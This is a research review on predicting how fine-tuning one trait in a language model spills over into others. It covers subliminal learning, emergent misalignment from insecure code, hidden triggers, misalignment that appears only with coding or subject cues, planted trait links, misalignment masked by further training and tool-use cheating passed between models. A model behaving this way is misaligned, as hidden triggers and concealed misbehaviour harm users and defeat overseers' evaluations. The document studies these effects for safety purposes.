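If Blank and colleagues are right, the student in subliminal learning learns a direction close to the teacher's, so adding the teacher's direction to an untrained model imitates the effect of that training in advance. Ordinary fine-tuning may not work this way. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on different traits, much of the change in activations was the same for every trait.

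Steering also uses the same questions and answers that define the outcome. Output-shift similarity uses only the probabilities of numbers, so it is more surprising that it predicts anything about favorite cities.

Blank and colleagues tested whether steering predicts how well a student picks up the teacher's own preference. Across 16 animals, they found a correlation of 0.752 in Qwen2.5 between the effect of steering and the student's preference after training. Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and students didn't learn to prefer any of them. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student needed ten passes through the data to learn that preference instead of two.

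How strongly the teacher states its preference is a simpler measure that may do about as well for this narrower task. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that it was a comparable predictor and took less compute when students trained on sampled outputs. But when students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, teachers that stated a preference about equally strongly could pass on very different amounts of it.

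### Taking out the diagonal

The correlations in the table include the 30 cells where the teacher's trait and the student's answer are the same. These cells can raise a measure's score even if the measure contains no information about which different traits affect each other. In the invented three-color example, a measure that rates every color as identical to itself and equally unlike all the others would have a correlation of 0.74 with the centered spillover.

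The inflation should be smaller with 30 traits, because only one cell in 30 is on the diagonal. For colors trained by SFT, leaving out the diagonal lowers the final correlation from 0.63 to 0.50 for output-shift similarity and from 0.80 to 0.74 for steering, so steering's lead grows.

The diagonal mattered more when Zhao and Zhong had teachers write Python code instead of numbers. They adapted output-shift similarity to compare the probabilities of 100 common tokens. The correlations ranged from 0.12 for trees to 0.44 for colors with the diagonal, but only from 0.04 to 0.26 without it. Most teachers write code or prose, so these weaker results may better indicate how output shifts would perform in practice.

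### Which answer gains most

Another answer often gains more than the teacher's own trait, as happened with the vermilion teacher. In 56.4% of cases, at least one answer from the same group, such as another shade of red, gained more. Studies that test only the teacher's own trait can miss this kind of transfer. For example, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found strong transfer through paraphrased sentences for only two of five animals. If a student had come to prefer a related animal instead, the study might have missed it.

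The answer that gains the most log-probability in training is not always the one the student is most likely to give. After training with the vermilion teacher, "red" had gained the most, but "scarlet" had 82.87% of the probability among the 30 color names. "Red" had 17.03%, and "vermilion" had 0.0014%.

Zhao and Zhong compared the measures with gains in log-probability. They also built a matrix from the final probabilities of the answers, and its off-diagonal cells had a correlation with the log-probability gains of only 0.26 for colors, 0.31 for animals and 0.46 for cities. A measure that predicts the gains well could therefore be poor at predicting what a student will say.

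### Agreement grows during training

The measures predicted early changes poorly. For colors, the off-diagonal correlation rose during training from 0.14 to 0.50 for output-shift similarity and from 0.15 to 0.74 for steering.

At first, nearly all the students changed in the same way. Zhao and Zhong measured this with effective rank, which estimates how many separate patterns make up a matrix. It was 1.09 after 43 training steps and 4.74 after 471, when training ended. With the vermilion teacher, all four shades of red had gained similar amounts by step 50, and "red" and "scarlet" gained more than the other two only later. A researcher who tested either measure on a short training run could easily conclude that it didn't work.

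Zhao and Zhong also used activation directions to choose pairs of colors before training. They gave each teacher two favorite colors, using 50 pairs with similar directions and 50 with opposed ones. They compared each student with a control student whose teacher loved two unnamed colors. In 58% of the opposed pairs, the student liked one color more than the control did and the other less, compared with 22% of the similar pairs. This suggests the directions can help predict whether two preferences will change together when both are trained, though each pair had only one training run.

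### What the contest leaves out

The comparison did not include an LLM judge or SAE features. A judge might do well on these traits, because transfer was strongest within obvious groups such as shades of red, but nobody has tested whether it would do better than steering.

A favorite color is also a much simpler trait than sycophancy or power-seeking, and the student may not have acquired a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment with a teacher that loves owls can't show whether the student learns to like owls or just becomes more likely to mention them. Kim and Choi found some evidence for the second explanation. A judge told that it hated an animal largely kept the same preference for larger or smaller numbers as one told that it loved the animal, so most of the signal in the numbers seemed to come from mentioning the animal.

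Even simple preferences don't always transfer. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested additional preferences, for actors and politicians, as well as a chess task and another model. The strength of subliminal learning varied between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost none.

It might still be possible to compare the measures in the same way on more serious traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can also pass on a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat on tasks that involve using tools, though the results are sensitive to the exact setup.

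Zhao and Zhong's evidence is also correlational. Zhao, Wu and colleagues changed the distance between prompts and then checked whether spillover changed, but Zhao and Zhong didn't do the same with the similarity between output shifts. Blank and colleagues' experiments give some causal support to activation directions, but they test how the teacher's own trait reaches the student, not why one trait spills over into another.

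### Other partial contests

No published study appears to have compared output divergence, an LLM judge's similarity ratings and SAE overlap on the same spillover matrix. Hunter and colleagues compared prompting with forecasts by language models, and Minegishi and colleagues compared SAE features with a judge as ways to filter data, but neither group tested all three kinds of measure.

Ong and colleagues compared how well several measures predict the side effects of steering. For each behavior they steered toward, they ranked the effects on the other behaviors and compared that ranking with the one each measure predicted. The table shows the range of average rank correlations across their three models.

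| Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the written scoring rubrics | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Average effect on each behavior of steering toward the others | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Cosine between activation directions | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Direction carried forward through the model's layers | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| Measured effects of the most similar behavior | 0.47 to 0.52 |

The last forecast requires steering experiments on other behaviors. Among the forecasts that don't, Ong and colleagues did best when they estimated how later layers would transform the direction. Comparing descriptions was almost useless, but they compared the texts directly instead of asking a capable language model to judge the behaviors.

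In Liu and colleagues' results for values, activations did better than replies, and replies did better than descriptions, which fits both rankings. But their sentence encoder is neither a divergence nor an LLM judge, so their study doesn't cover all three families either.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses SAE features to predict how fine-tuning a model in one subject will change its performance in others, and compares them with simpler measures. Neither raw feature activations nor the similarity between activations in different subjects correlated strongly with the changes. The study measures performance rather than traits, so it doesn't show whether SAE features would predict a rise in sycophancy or spite.

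### Why the correlations can't be ranked across studies

Steering's best correlation, 0.81, is not directly comparable with the 0.58 that Hunter and colleagues reached with system prompts, because the two figures measure success at different tasks. Zhao and Zhong removed the row and column averages, kept the diagonal and used Pearson correlations. Hunter and colleagues kept the averages, left out the diagonal and used rank correlations across several models at once.

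The invented color example shows how much the treatment of averages can matter. Suppose one forecast contains only the column averages and another is a perfect forecast of the centered table. These are their Pearson correlations with the table before and after double-centering:

| Forecast | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| Column averages | 0.74 | Undefined, because every value becomes 0 |
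| Perfect centered values | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The ranking of the same two forecasts reverses when the scoring changes. A researcher who saw only the 0.74 from one study and the 1.00 from another could not tell whether the difference came from the measures or the scoring.

Real results show similar differences. Hunter and colleagues forecast SFT spillover best from the effect of the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.71. Zhao and Zhong compared the off-diagonal cells of different models after double-centering and found median correlations of 0.32 for cities, 0.30 for colors and 0.13 for animals. Some of the gap between the two studies probably comes from removing the drift, and some from training on numbers, since subliminal learning depends on associations specific to one model, but the data don't show how much each contributes.

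Noise in a matrix also limits how high any correlation with it can be. Ong and colleagues built their matrix twice from different prompts, and the two versions' rankings of each steered behavior's effects correlated at 0.83 to 0.91. Zhao and Zhong trained each student only once, so there is no corresponding estimate of the limit for their results. If half of the variance in their spillover were random, the best possible forecast would correlate with it at about 0.7.

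A measure's score also depends on which traits are tested. Zhao and Zhong's colors include both near neighbors, such as scarlet and crimson, and obvious contrasts, such as red and blue, so a measure can score well by telling broad groups of colors apart. With 30 shades of red, the same measure might score much lower. The 900 cells in each matrix can also make the results look more certain than they are, because they come from only 30 trained students.

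## How much depends on the training run?

Researchers calculate the distance between two traits before training, but the side effects also depend on how the model is trained. Hunter and colleagues trained the same 24 traits in the same models with SFT and with GRPO, and the two sets of side effects correlated at only 0.42. Simple calculus helps explain why by identifying what must overlap for training on one trait to change another.

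### One step of training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps. Let θ be the list of weights, and let *A*(θ) and *B*(θ) be the model's average scores for the two traits. The gradient ∇*A* has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the score for trait A rises as that weight increases. The simplest way to raise A is to move every weight in proportion to its entry:

Δθ = η ∇*A*

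The step size η is a small positive number. To find the effect on trait B, multiply each weight's movement by that weight's effect on B and add up the results:

Δ*B* ≈ ∇*B* · Δθ = η (∇*A* · ∇*B*)

So the change in B is the step size η times the inner product of the two gradients. Trait B rises if the weight changes that raise A mostly raise B too, falls if they mostly lower it, and stays the same if the effects cancel out. This first-order approximation ignores how the gradients change as the weights move. The error is roughly proportional to η², so it is small for a single small step.

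Minegishi and colleagues' derivation for SAE features has the same form, but its inner product compares directions in the activations rather than in the weights.

### The same traits in different weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇*A* = (2, 1), ∇*B* = (1, −2) and a step size of 0.1. Here is what one step of training on trait A does under four setups:

| Weights trained | Step | Change in A | Change in B |
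|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.2, 0.1) | +0.5 | 0 |
| First only | (0.2, 0) | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Second only | (0, 0.1) | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Both, using Adam | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.3 | −0.1 |

With both weights, the inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so training on A doesn't change B. Freezing the second weight makes B rise, because that weight's effect no longer cancels the first's. Freezing the first makes B fall. The last row uses Adam, a common optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so training on A changes B even when a plain gradient step would not.

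The untrained model is the same in all four rows, so any distance calculated from its replies or activations would be the same too. But trait B rises in one row, falls in two and doesn't change in the other.

### Early layers and late layers

Developers who train only some of a model's layers are choosing which weights to change. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the effect of this choice in their study of how unsafe or sycophantic advice spreads between topics. The study covers one trait across topics rather than two different traits, but the question of which weights to train is the same.

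Their forecasts use a transform called the probit, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. If *z* is the transformed rate, then

*z* in another topic ≈ α + β × *z* in the training topic

The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads as the model learns it. In all 14 pairs of topics, a single line fitted the five models well (*R*² of at least 0.9).

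Most training choices moved models along the line without changing its slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope for unsafe advice differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and by at most 0.13 across strengths of weight decay, which discourages large weights. These choices reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less in the training topic.

The slope depended on which layers were trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 with only the first three layers trained and 0.37 with only the last three. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For OLMo-3-7B, trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 with the first three layers, 0.82 with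 all layers and 0.69 with the last three.

The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy, which was nearly as common in other topics as in the training topic either way. A forecaster therefore can't assume that late-layer training reduces the spread to other topics by the same amount for every trait.

Activation directions didn't show the effect either. When the group steered Qwen2.5-14B toward unsafe advice, steering at the middle layers produced the most unsafe replies, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. How well a direction steers at a given layer evidently doesn't predict how far the effects of training that layer will spread.

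### When training stops

The effect of one small training step is a poor guide to the effect of a long run unless the gradients stay roughly the same. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) examined when that approximation holds for fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. It often held when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the models had learned in pretraining. However, they did not study personality traits, and their models predate today's chat assistants.

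Emergent misalignment doesn't increase steadily during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and looked for the last copy with no statistically significant increase in misalignment over a matched model trained on secure code. By that point, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached it at step 8 of 40 in both runs. Qwen3-235B reached it at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, although only the random seed differed. Some of these copies may already have been slightly more misaligned, but by too little for the test to detect.

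At first sight, this conflicts with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that shorter training reduces the spread mainly by reducing what the model learns. The shape of the probit line may explain part of the difference. Take an invented line with α = −2 and β = 0.6:

| Rate in the training topic | Rate in another topic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 99% | 27% |

As the score on the training topic rises by its last four points, scores on other topics change by eleven points. A model near the top of the scale can therefore seem to have finished learning while its behavior on other topics is still changing quickly. But writing insecure code and giving malicious advice are different traits, so they may not follow this pattern at all.

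The learning rate also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

Later training can reverse a side effect. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) briefly trained a small Qwen model on lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls, and a matched copy on lists from a neutral teacher. Xu then gave both models the same further training, which contained nothing from the owl teacher. Xu designed three versions of this further training, after which the effect of the owl data on the relative log-probability of the owl answer was −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658, respectively.

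Those versions were deliberately extreme, but ordinary further training also produced effects of both signs, positive in 29 of 42 cases and negative in 13. A calculation that covered all eight steps of the later training predicted every sign correctly. Calculations that covered only the first one, two or four steps did worse than simple baselines. Forecasting the final effect seems to require knowing what the model will train on next.

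Xu also found that the optimizer can carry part of the effect. Many optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. Copying only the momentum from the owl run into the neutral run did not immediately change the model's weights or activations, but they changed increasingly as training continued. So two models can be identical by any measure of outputs or activations and still respond differently to training on the same data, if the optimizer keeps its state from earlier training.

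Some changes are unrelated to the trait in the training data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on data with no favorite animal still became more or less likely to name particular animals, in no consistent direction. Probabilities that started higher tended to fluctuate more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. This is partly to be expected, because increasing a probability by half raises 20% to 30% but 1% only to 1.5%. A forecast of raw rates could therefore score well based only on which answers were common before training.

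### Small changes to the weights

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, for a simplified setting, keeping weight changes small isn't enough to avoid side effects. They fine-tune a model that outputs numbers, using gradient descent to reduce its squared error on a few examples. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs.

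The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output for an input *x* is θ · *x*. Suppose we want to raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1. Training on this example with gradient descent can move the weights θ only in the direction of that input, so it adds (1, 0) to them. This also raises the output for another input, (0.6, 0.8), by 0.6. A smaller change to the weights would reduce this side effect, but the output for (1, 0) would then rise by less than 1.

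In a more complicated model, each output has its own gradient with respect to the weights. The gradients for the training examples span what Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space, which contains the directions in which training can initially move the weights. For each direction in that space, they calculate the average squared change in the other outputs per unit of movement. The smallest of these values is γ², and γ is the tangent-space overlap. In the linear example, there is only one direction and γ² is 0.6², or 0.36. Their theorem then gives a lower bound:

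spillover ≥ *c* × (γ × ‖*r*‖ / σ)²

Here ‖*r*‖ is the total size of the change needed to fit the training examples, σ is the most that a unit of weight movement can change the training outputs, and *c* is a constant. The theorem also requires ‖*r*‖ to be small enough for the gradients to stay nearly constant. In the linear example, the spillover is half of 0.36, or 0.18.

The bound weakens as the number of training examples grows. Suppose we add a second training example, (0, 1). Now the weights can also move along (0.8, −0.6), which has no effect on the output for (0.6, 0.8), so γ falls to 0. Spillover may still happen, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The bound may therefore be of little use for a run with thousands of examples, such as the 6,000 coding tasks that produced emergent misalignment.

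Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with linear models and small neural networks, including one with a single attention layer. Spillover increased with overlap. Penalizing weight changes made them smaller, but a large overlap still produced large spillover. Spillover also increased when the other inputs were more spread out, which put them farther from the training examples. In the linear model, for example, the output for (6, 8) would rise by 6 instead of 0.6. A measure of distance between inputs would have ranked these cases in the wrong order.

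Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the explanation in real language models will take further experiments. Even if it is confirmed, the bound would apply to the size of a change, not its direction. A developer could use it to predict that replies about revenge will change, but not whether they will become more or less spiteful.

### Many weak pushes

The gradients of a large model have billions of entries, but another theory leads to a similar calculation that uses only probabilities. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the hypothesis that the log-probability of a reply *r* to a prompt *x*, under a system prompt *s*, is roughly an inner product:

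log *p*(*r* | *x*, *s*) ≈ φ(*s*) · ψ(*x*, *r*)

The list φ depends only on the system prompt, and the list ψ depends only on the prompt and reply. Each has about 10,000 numbers, far fewer than the texts a model could read or write. In lecture notes on the theory, Syla and Li (2026) also assume that fine-tuning leaves ψ nearly unchanged and mainly moves φ for the empty system prompt, in a direction set by the sum of ψ over the training replies.

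If both assumptions hold, we can estimate which way a dataset will push trait B before training on it. Let *s*_B be a system prompt that asks for B. For each training reply, we calculate how much *s*_B raises its log-probability in the original model, and add up the results:

push toward B = Σ [log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *s*_B) − log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)]

If *s*_B makes each of 10,000 replies 1% more probable, the sum is about 100. No single reply would reveal anything about B, so an LLM judge that read a sample would probably see nothing unusual.

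The method described earlier for selecting preference pairs uses a version of this score. In one experiment, Aden-Ali and colleagues used the method to select pairs from data that contained no Spanish, with a system prompt that asked for replies in Spanish. The model trained on those pairs answered in Spanish without being asked. This is good evidence that the score contains information about what training will do. But they chose the data to produce a known trait, and it is harder to forecast the side effects of data chosen for another purpose.

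They also warn that the method may work less well for SFT. Replies written to show trait A all push in much the same direction, which can hide the small differences the score relies on. The score also doesn't account for training settings. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that when the student imitated lists of numbers, LoRA with few added weights passed on a hidden trait from much less data than LoRA with more. When the student learned from preference pairs chosen by Aden-Ali's method, more added weights led to more transfer instead.

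A developer can also change the effect of training without changing the replies in the training data, and a forecast based only on those replies would miss this. One method, inoculation prompting, edits the training prompts so that they openly ask for the bad behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Tan and colleagues in which this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, though certain prompts can still bring the behavior back. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares inoculation prompting with adding the persona vector for evil to the model's activations during training. Adding the vector made the gradient weaken the evil direction instead of strengthening it. Inoculation prompting shifted the gradient the same way, but less.

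Superficial properties of the replies matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models alternately on harmful and harmless data. The models seemed to recover from misalignment very quickly, but most of that speed disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the replies.

### SFT and GRPO

The difference between SFT and GRPO combines several of these effects. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, results from other models trained with the same method predicted a model's side effects better than results from that model trained with the other method. Some of the disagreement between methods must be noise, because they did each run only once. But noise should also reduce the agreement between models trained with the same method, which was much higher.

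These figures don't isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because the SFT and GRPO runs also differed in their text and amount of training. SFT used replies written mostly by Claude, and the Qwen models saw each reply once. GRPO used the models' own replies and ran for up to 15 steps, stopping early if the average reward stayed high.

The gradient formula suggests one reason for the difference. GRPO rewards the score for trait A, so its steps roughly follow ∇*A*. SFT instead follows the gradient of the log-probability of the example replies, which we can call *g*_A. The side effects of SFT are then

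effect of A on B ≈ η (*g*_A · ∇*B*)

effect of B on A ≈ η (*g*_B · ∇*A*)

These two need not be equal. If the replies that show cooperation are also curt, *g*_A includes a push toward curtness, which may lower agreeableness. Training on agreeable replies need not have a similar side effect.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) includes a theorem that influence between two training examples is symmetric. To first order, one step of training on example A changes the log-probability of example B by as much as a step on B changes that of A. Spillover compares training examples with a judge's scores on different questions, so the theorem is compatible with both the weak symmetry of SFT and the stronger symmetry of GRPO, though nobody has measured the gradients to check.

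GRPO also can't strengthen a behavior that never appears in the model's replies, whereas SFT can supply examples of it. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated model that chooses among 16 replies to each of 512 prompts. The reward was the same in every run, but a trait that the reward ignored rose when it was more common among good replies, fell when it was more common among bad ones, and couldn't change when no reply showed it.

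They found a similar pattern in a real model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which they trained with GRPO on math problems. Before training, they picked five SAE features that were most active in correct solutions, five that were most active in wrong ones, and five with no relation to correctness. Over 20 steps, the features linked to correct solutions generally rose, those linked to wrong ones generally fell, and the unrelated ones stayed close to where they began. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. A feature's correlation with reward before training indicated the direction of its change, but not its size or its course over the run.

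This suggests a forecasting method for GRPO. A researcher could sample the untrained model's replies to the training prompts, score them for both A and B, and check whether the scores rise together. Hunter and colleagues did not try this, and it would not suit SFT, where the training replies come from a source other than the model.

A distance that ignores the training method must give the same forecast for SFT and GRPO, and likewise for early and late layers. If the two methods' side effects correlate at 0.42, a single forecast equal to their average would still correlate with each at √((1 + 0.42)/2), or about 0.84. No distance tested so far has correlated nearly that well on a range of serious traits, so ignoring the training method can explain only part of their error.

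## How can a measure be fooled, and what test would catch it?

A measure that ignores the training method loses some accuracy on every pair of traits. Other mistakes are harder to notice. A measure can correlate well with spillover overall and still be badly wrong about one pair, or it can score well only because the test was easy.

### Links that somebody built

Hahm and colleagues planted links between traits by adding documents to the training text. Another researcher tied traits together more directly, using LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). The first pair was writing in capitals and loving owls, in the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The recipe has four steps:

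1. Train an adapter that makes the model write in capitals, then freeze it.
2. With the adapter attached, train the model's own weights to answer as a lover of owls would.
3. With the adapter detached, train the same weights to answer normally. Alternate between this and step 2.
4. Throw the adapter away.

The resulting model behaves normally until something puts it back into the internal state the adapter had produced. The researcher tried five ways of doing this, and four strongly brought out the love of owls: starting the model's reply in capitals, adding a "capitals" direction to its activations, showing it six examples, and training a new adapter. A system prompt asking for capitals did not.

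The researcher then linked owls to a misaligned persona, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an adapter trained on bad financial advice. After fresh training on the same advice, the model named owls as its favorite animal 91.7% of the time. After training on two other harmful datasets, not used to create the link, it did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time. This suggests that owls were linked at least partly to misalignment in general, not only to finance.

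A similar method can weaken a link that already exists. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the model underneath it to answer unrelated prompts as the original model would. These are the rates after fresh training on three kinds of bad advice, in the original model and in the edited one:

| Training data | Bad advice on the same subject | Broad misalignment |
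|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56% → 46% | 26% → 11% |
| Financial | 90.3% → 91.9% | 50.9% → 26% |
| Sports | 89.5% → 90.8% | 21.5% → 8.9% |

The edited model learned to give bad financial and sports advice as readily as before, but the habit spread about half as much.

Most of the measures covered so far would miss such edits. An LLM judge that reads descriptions would miss them, and so would a comparison of ordinary replies, as with the links that Hahm and colleagues planted. The best forecast in Hunter and colleagues' tests was based on the effect of the same training on other models. It would fail too, because the other models don't have the link. Prompting for one trait exposed Hahm and colleagues' links but failed for capitals, perhaps because a model that follows a system prompt is still playing the role of its default assistant.

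Steering looks more promising, since adding the capitals direction did produce the owl behavior. The cosine similarity between the capitals and owl directions could still miss the link, because the link may lie in how later layers respond to the capitals direction. Nobody has checked this or looked for the link in SAE features.

These models would make good test cases because we know what the answer should be. A researcher could calculate a measure on the original model and on an edited copy. Compared with the original, the two traits should be closer in a copy with an added link and farther apart in a copy with a weakened one. If the measure gives the same value for both copies, it isn't sensitive to what makes traits change together in that model, however well it does on ordinary pairs. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a planted link may be stronger and cleaner than a natural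 one.

### Traits that appear only with a cue

An average score can also miss a real side effect. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning could make a model misaligned only when a user's message contained a particular trigger. Cues that nobody planted can have a similar effect. When models trained on insecure code had to answer the study's usual questions in a Python template, the rate of misaligned answers rose in every model, including some that had seemed unaffected. The researchers also trained models on lists of numbers from a teacher model told to be evil, and misalignment increased as the format of the questions came closer to that of the training data.

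Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how easily a test can miss such a side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked the usual questions with and without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, coding system prompt |
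|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

If one in 50 probe prompts asked for a Python string, the average rate for GPT-4o would stay below 1%, and a researcher would probably record no spillover.

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and its score on a standard truthfulness test didn't fall. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

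They also found that GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes gives misaligned answers if the question mentions an educational purpose. This changes the interpretation of one of the first experiments on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on the same data had seemed safe, suggesting that the apparent intent behind the code determined whether a model became misaligned. Further training on harmless chat can also hide misalignment. Even after 10,000 such examples, a model could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

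Another group found that a small difference between training and test prompts can change how strongly a trait appears, even when the difference has nothing to do with the trait. They repeated seven experiments on inoculation prompting, but in some runs they replaced the request for bad behavior with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about the planet Venus, and used the same sentence in every training example. This often weakened the trained traits in tests without the sentence. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt also showed noticeably less misalignment when tested under "You are a helpful assistant". However, irrelevant sentences made the Spanish and capitals traits spread more widely, and the group trained only one model per condition.

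Testing a measure can give the wrong result if the probe prompts miss a side effect. Suppose training on A produces B only in replies to coding prompts. If the probe prompts contain no code, the spillover matrix will show zero for A's effect on B. The test will then count a measure as wrong if it correctly found A and B to be close, and as right if it missed the link.

The remedy is to score trait B in several contexts and report each result separately. The contexts should include the format and subject of the training data, several ordinary system prompts, and no system prompt. The highest of many noisy rates usually overstates the true rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and a researcher samples 100 replies in each of 20 contexts. The worst context will typically show about 3% even if fine-tuning had no side effect. A fairer test compares the highest rate with the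 highest rate from a control model trained on neutral data and tested in the same contexts.

Whoever does the training can look at the training data, so this test should catch the more common case, in which something in that data acts as the trigger. It won't find a secret trigger word that nobody thinks to try.

### The same replies from different internals

Output measures have a blind spot that no choice of probe prompts will remove. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that choose each output with the formula

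*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's final internal state after reading *x*, and *g*(*y*) is a list of numbers for output *y*. Language models choose their next token this way. Earlier work shows that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their states are varied enough, the states of one are a linear transformation of the states of the other.

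Internal measures can still give conflicting results, because a linear transformation can change angles. Suppose one model's directions for sycophancy and agreeableness are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. A second model has the same states, except that it adds the second number to the first. Its directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. If its lists *g*(*y*) compensate for the change, every reply has the same probability as in the first model, so the two models are indistinguishable on any prompt. Yet the cosine suggests that the traits are unrelated in the first model and close in the second.

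When two models' probabilities are only nearly equal, even the linear relationship between their states can disappear. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while their states remain far from any linear match. They built such pairs by rearranging one model's states and lengthening the lists *g*(*y*) in both. As the length went from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between the two models' states never exceeded 0.001, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

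The reason is that KL divergence gives almost no weight to outputs that almost never occur. Those outputs can matter a great deal after fine-tuning. In this invented example, two models give nearly the same replies:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.80% | 99.80% |
| Malicious | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| Joking | 0.01% | 0.19% |

The divergence between Model 1 and Model 2 is only 0.005 nats. If fine-tuning makes both unusual replies 400 times more probable relative to the normal reply, the malicious reply rises to 42% in Model 1 and to 2% in Model 2.

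The theorem shows that such cases can exist, but not that they are common. Nielsen and colleagues found that image classifiers trained twice on the same pictures could arrange the classes differently. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The two classifiers performed about equally well, but the KL divergence between them was 1.13, so they matched in performance more than in outputs. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks tended to have more similar states, which is somewhat reassuring about large models. The theory also covers only a model's last layer, but most of the activation directions in this literature come from the middle layers.

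Nielsen and colleagues also propose a distance between distributions that does limit how different the states can be. It compares log-probabilities instead of probabilities, so rare outputs count. If the distance is ε and the state has *M* numbers, the dissimilarity of the states can't exceed 2*M*ε on a scale from 0 to 1. With 4,096 numbers, the limit is useful only if ε is below 1/8,192. It was not useful even for the image classifiers, whose states had just two numbers.

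Output shifts also use log-probabilities, so they can register rare replies. But Zhao and Zhong's version gives less weight to outputs that were already improbable, so it may discard the information that matters here. A practical check is to find pairs of traits that are equally far apart by an output measure but not by an internal one, and train on those pairs first. If the spillover differs, the output measure missed something; otherwise, the internal measure picked up a difference that has no effect on behavior.

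### Style, and the ends of the scale

Shared style can link traits that have nothing else in common. For example, curt examples of certainty can lower the score for agreeableness. Using the same judge to rate similarity and score the replies adds a similar error. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that natural replies never show a single trait cleanly, so they can't tell how much of their spillover comes from the model and how much from the example data.

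A researcher can separate the effects of trait and style by writing the examples of trait A in two styles, such as curt and chatty, and training a model on each. Spillover that appears with both styles probably comes from the trait. Ibrahim and colleagues used cold rewrites as a control of this kind. The same rewriting can test the measure. If the distance between A and B changes when only the style changes, the measure partly reflects style.

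Scores near either end of the scale can also hide effects. A trait that already scores 0 can't fall, so training that would have lowered it seems to have no effect. In their symmetry test, Hunter and colleagues treated a trait as stuck if more than half of its original scores were at most 5 or at least 95. They ignored effects smaller than 0.1 on stuck traits, because a zero effect could mean either that the traits weren't linked or that the score had no room to move.

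Converting scores into logits makes small changes near the ends of the scale visible, but it also enlarges the judge's errors there. A fall from 2 to 0 changes the logit by 1.63, while a rise from 50 to 70 changes it by 0.84. So a judge that becomes slightly stricter about nearly spotless replies could produce a larger apparent side effect than an obvious change in the middle of the scale.

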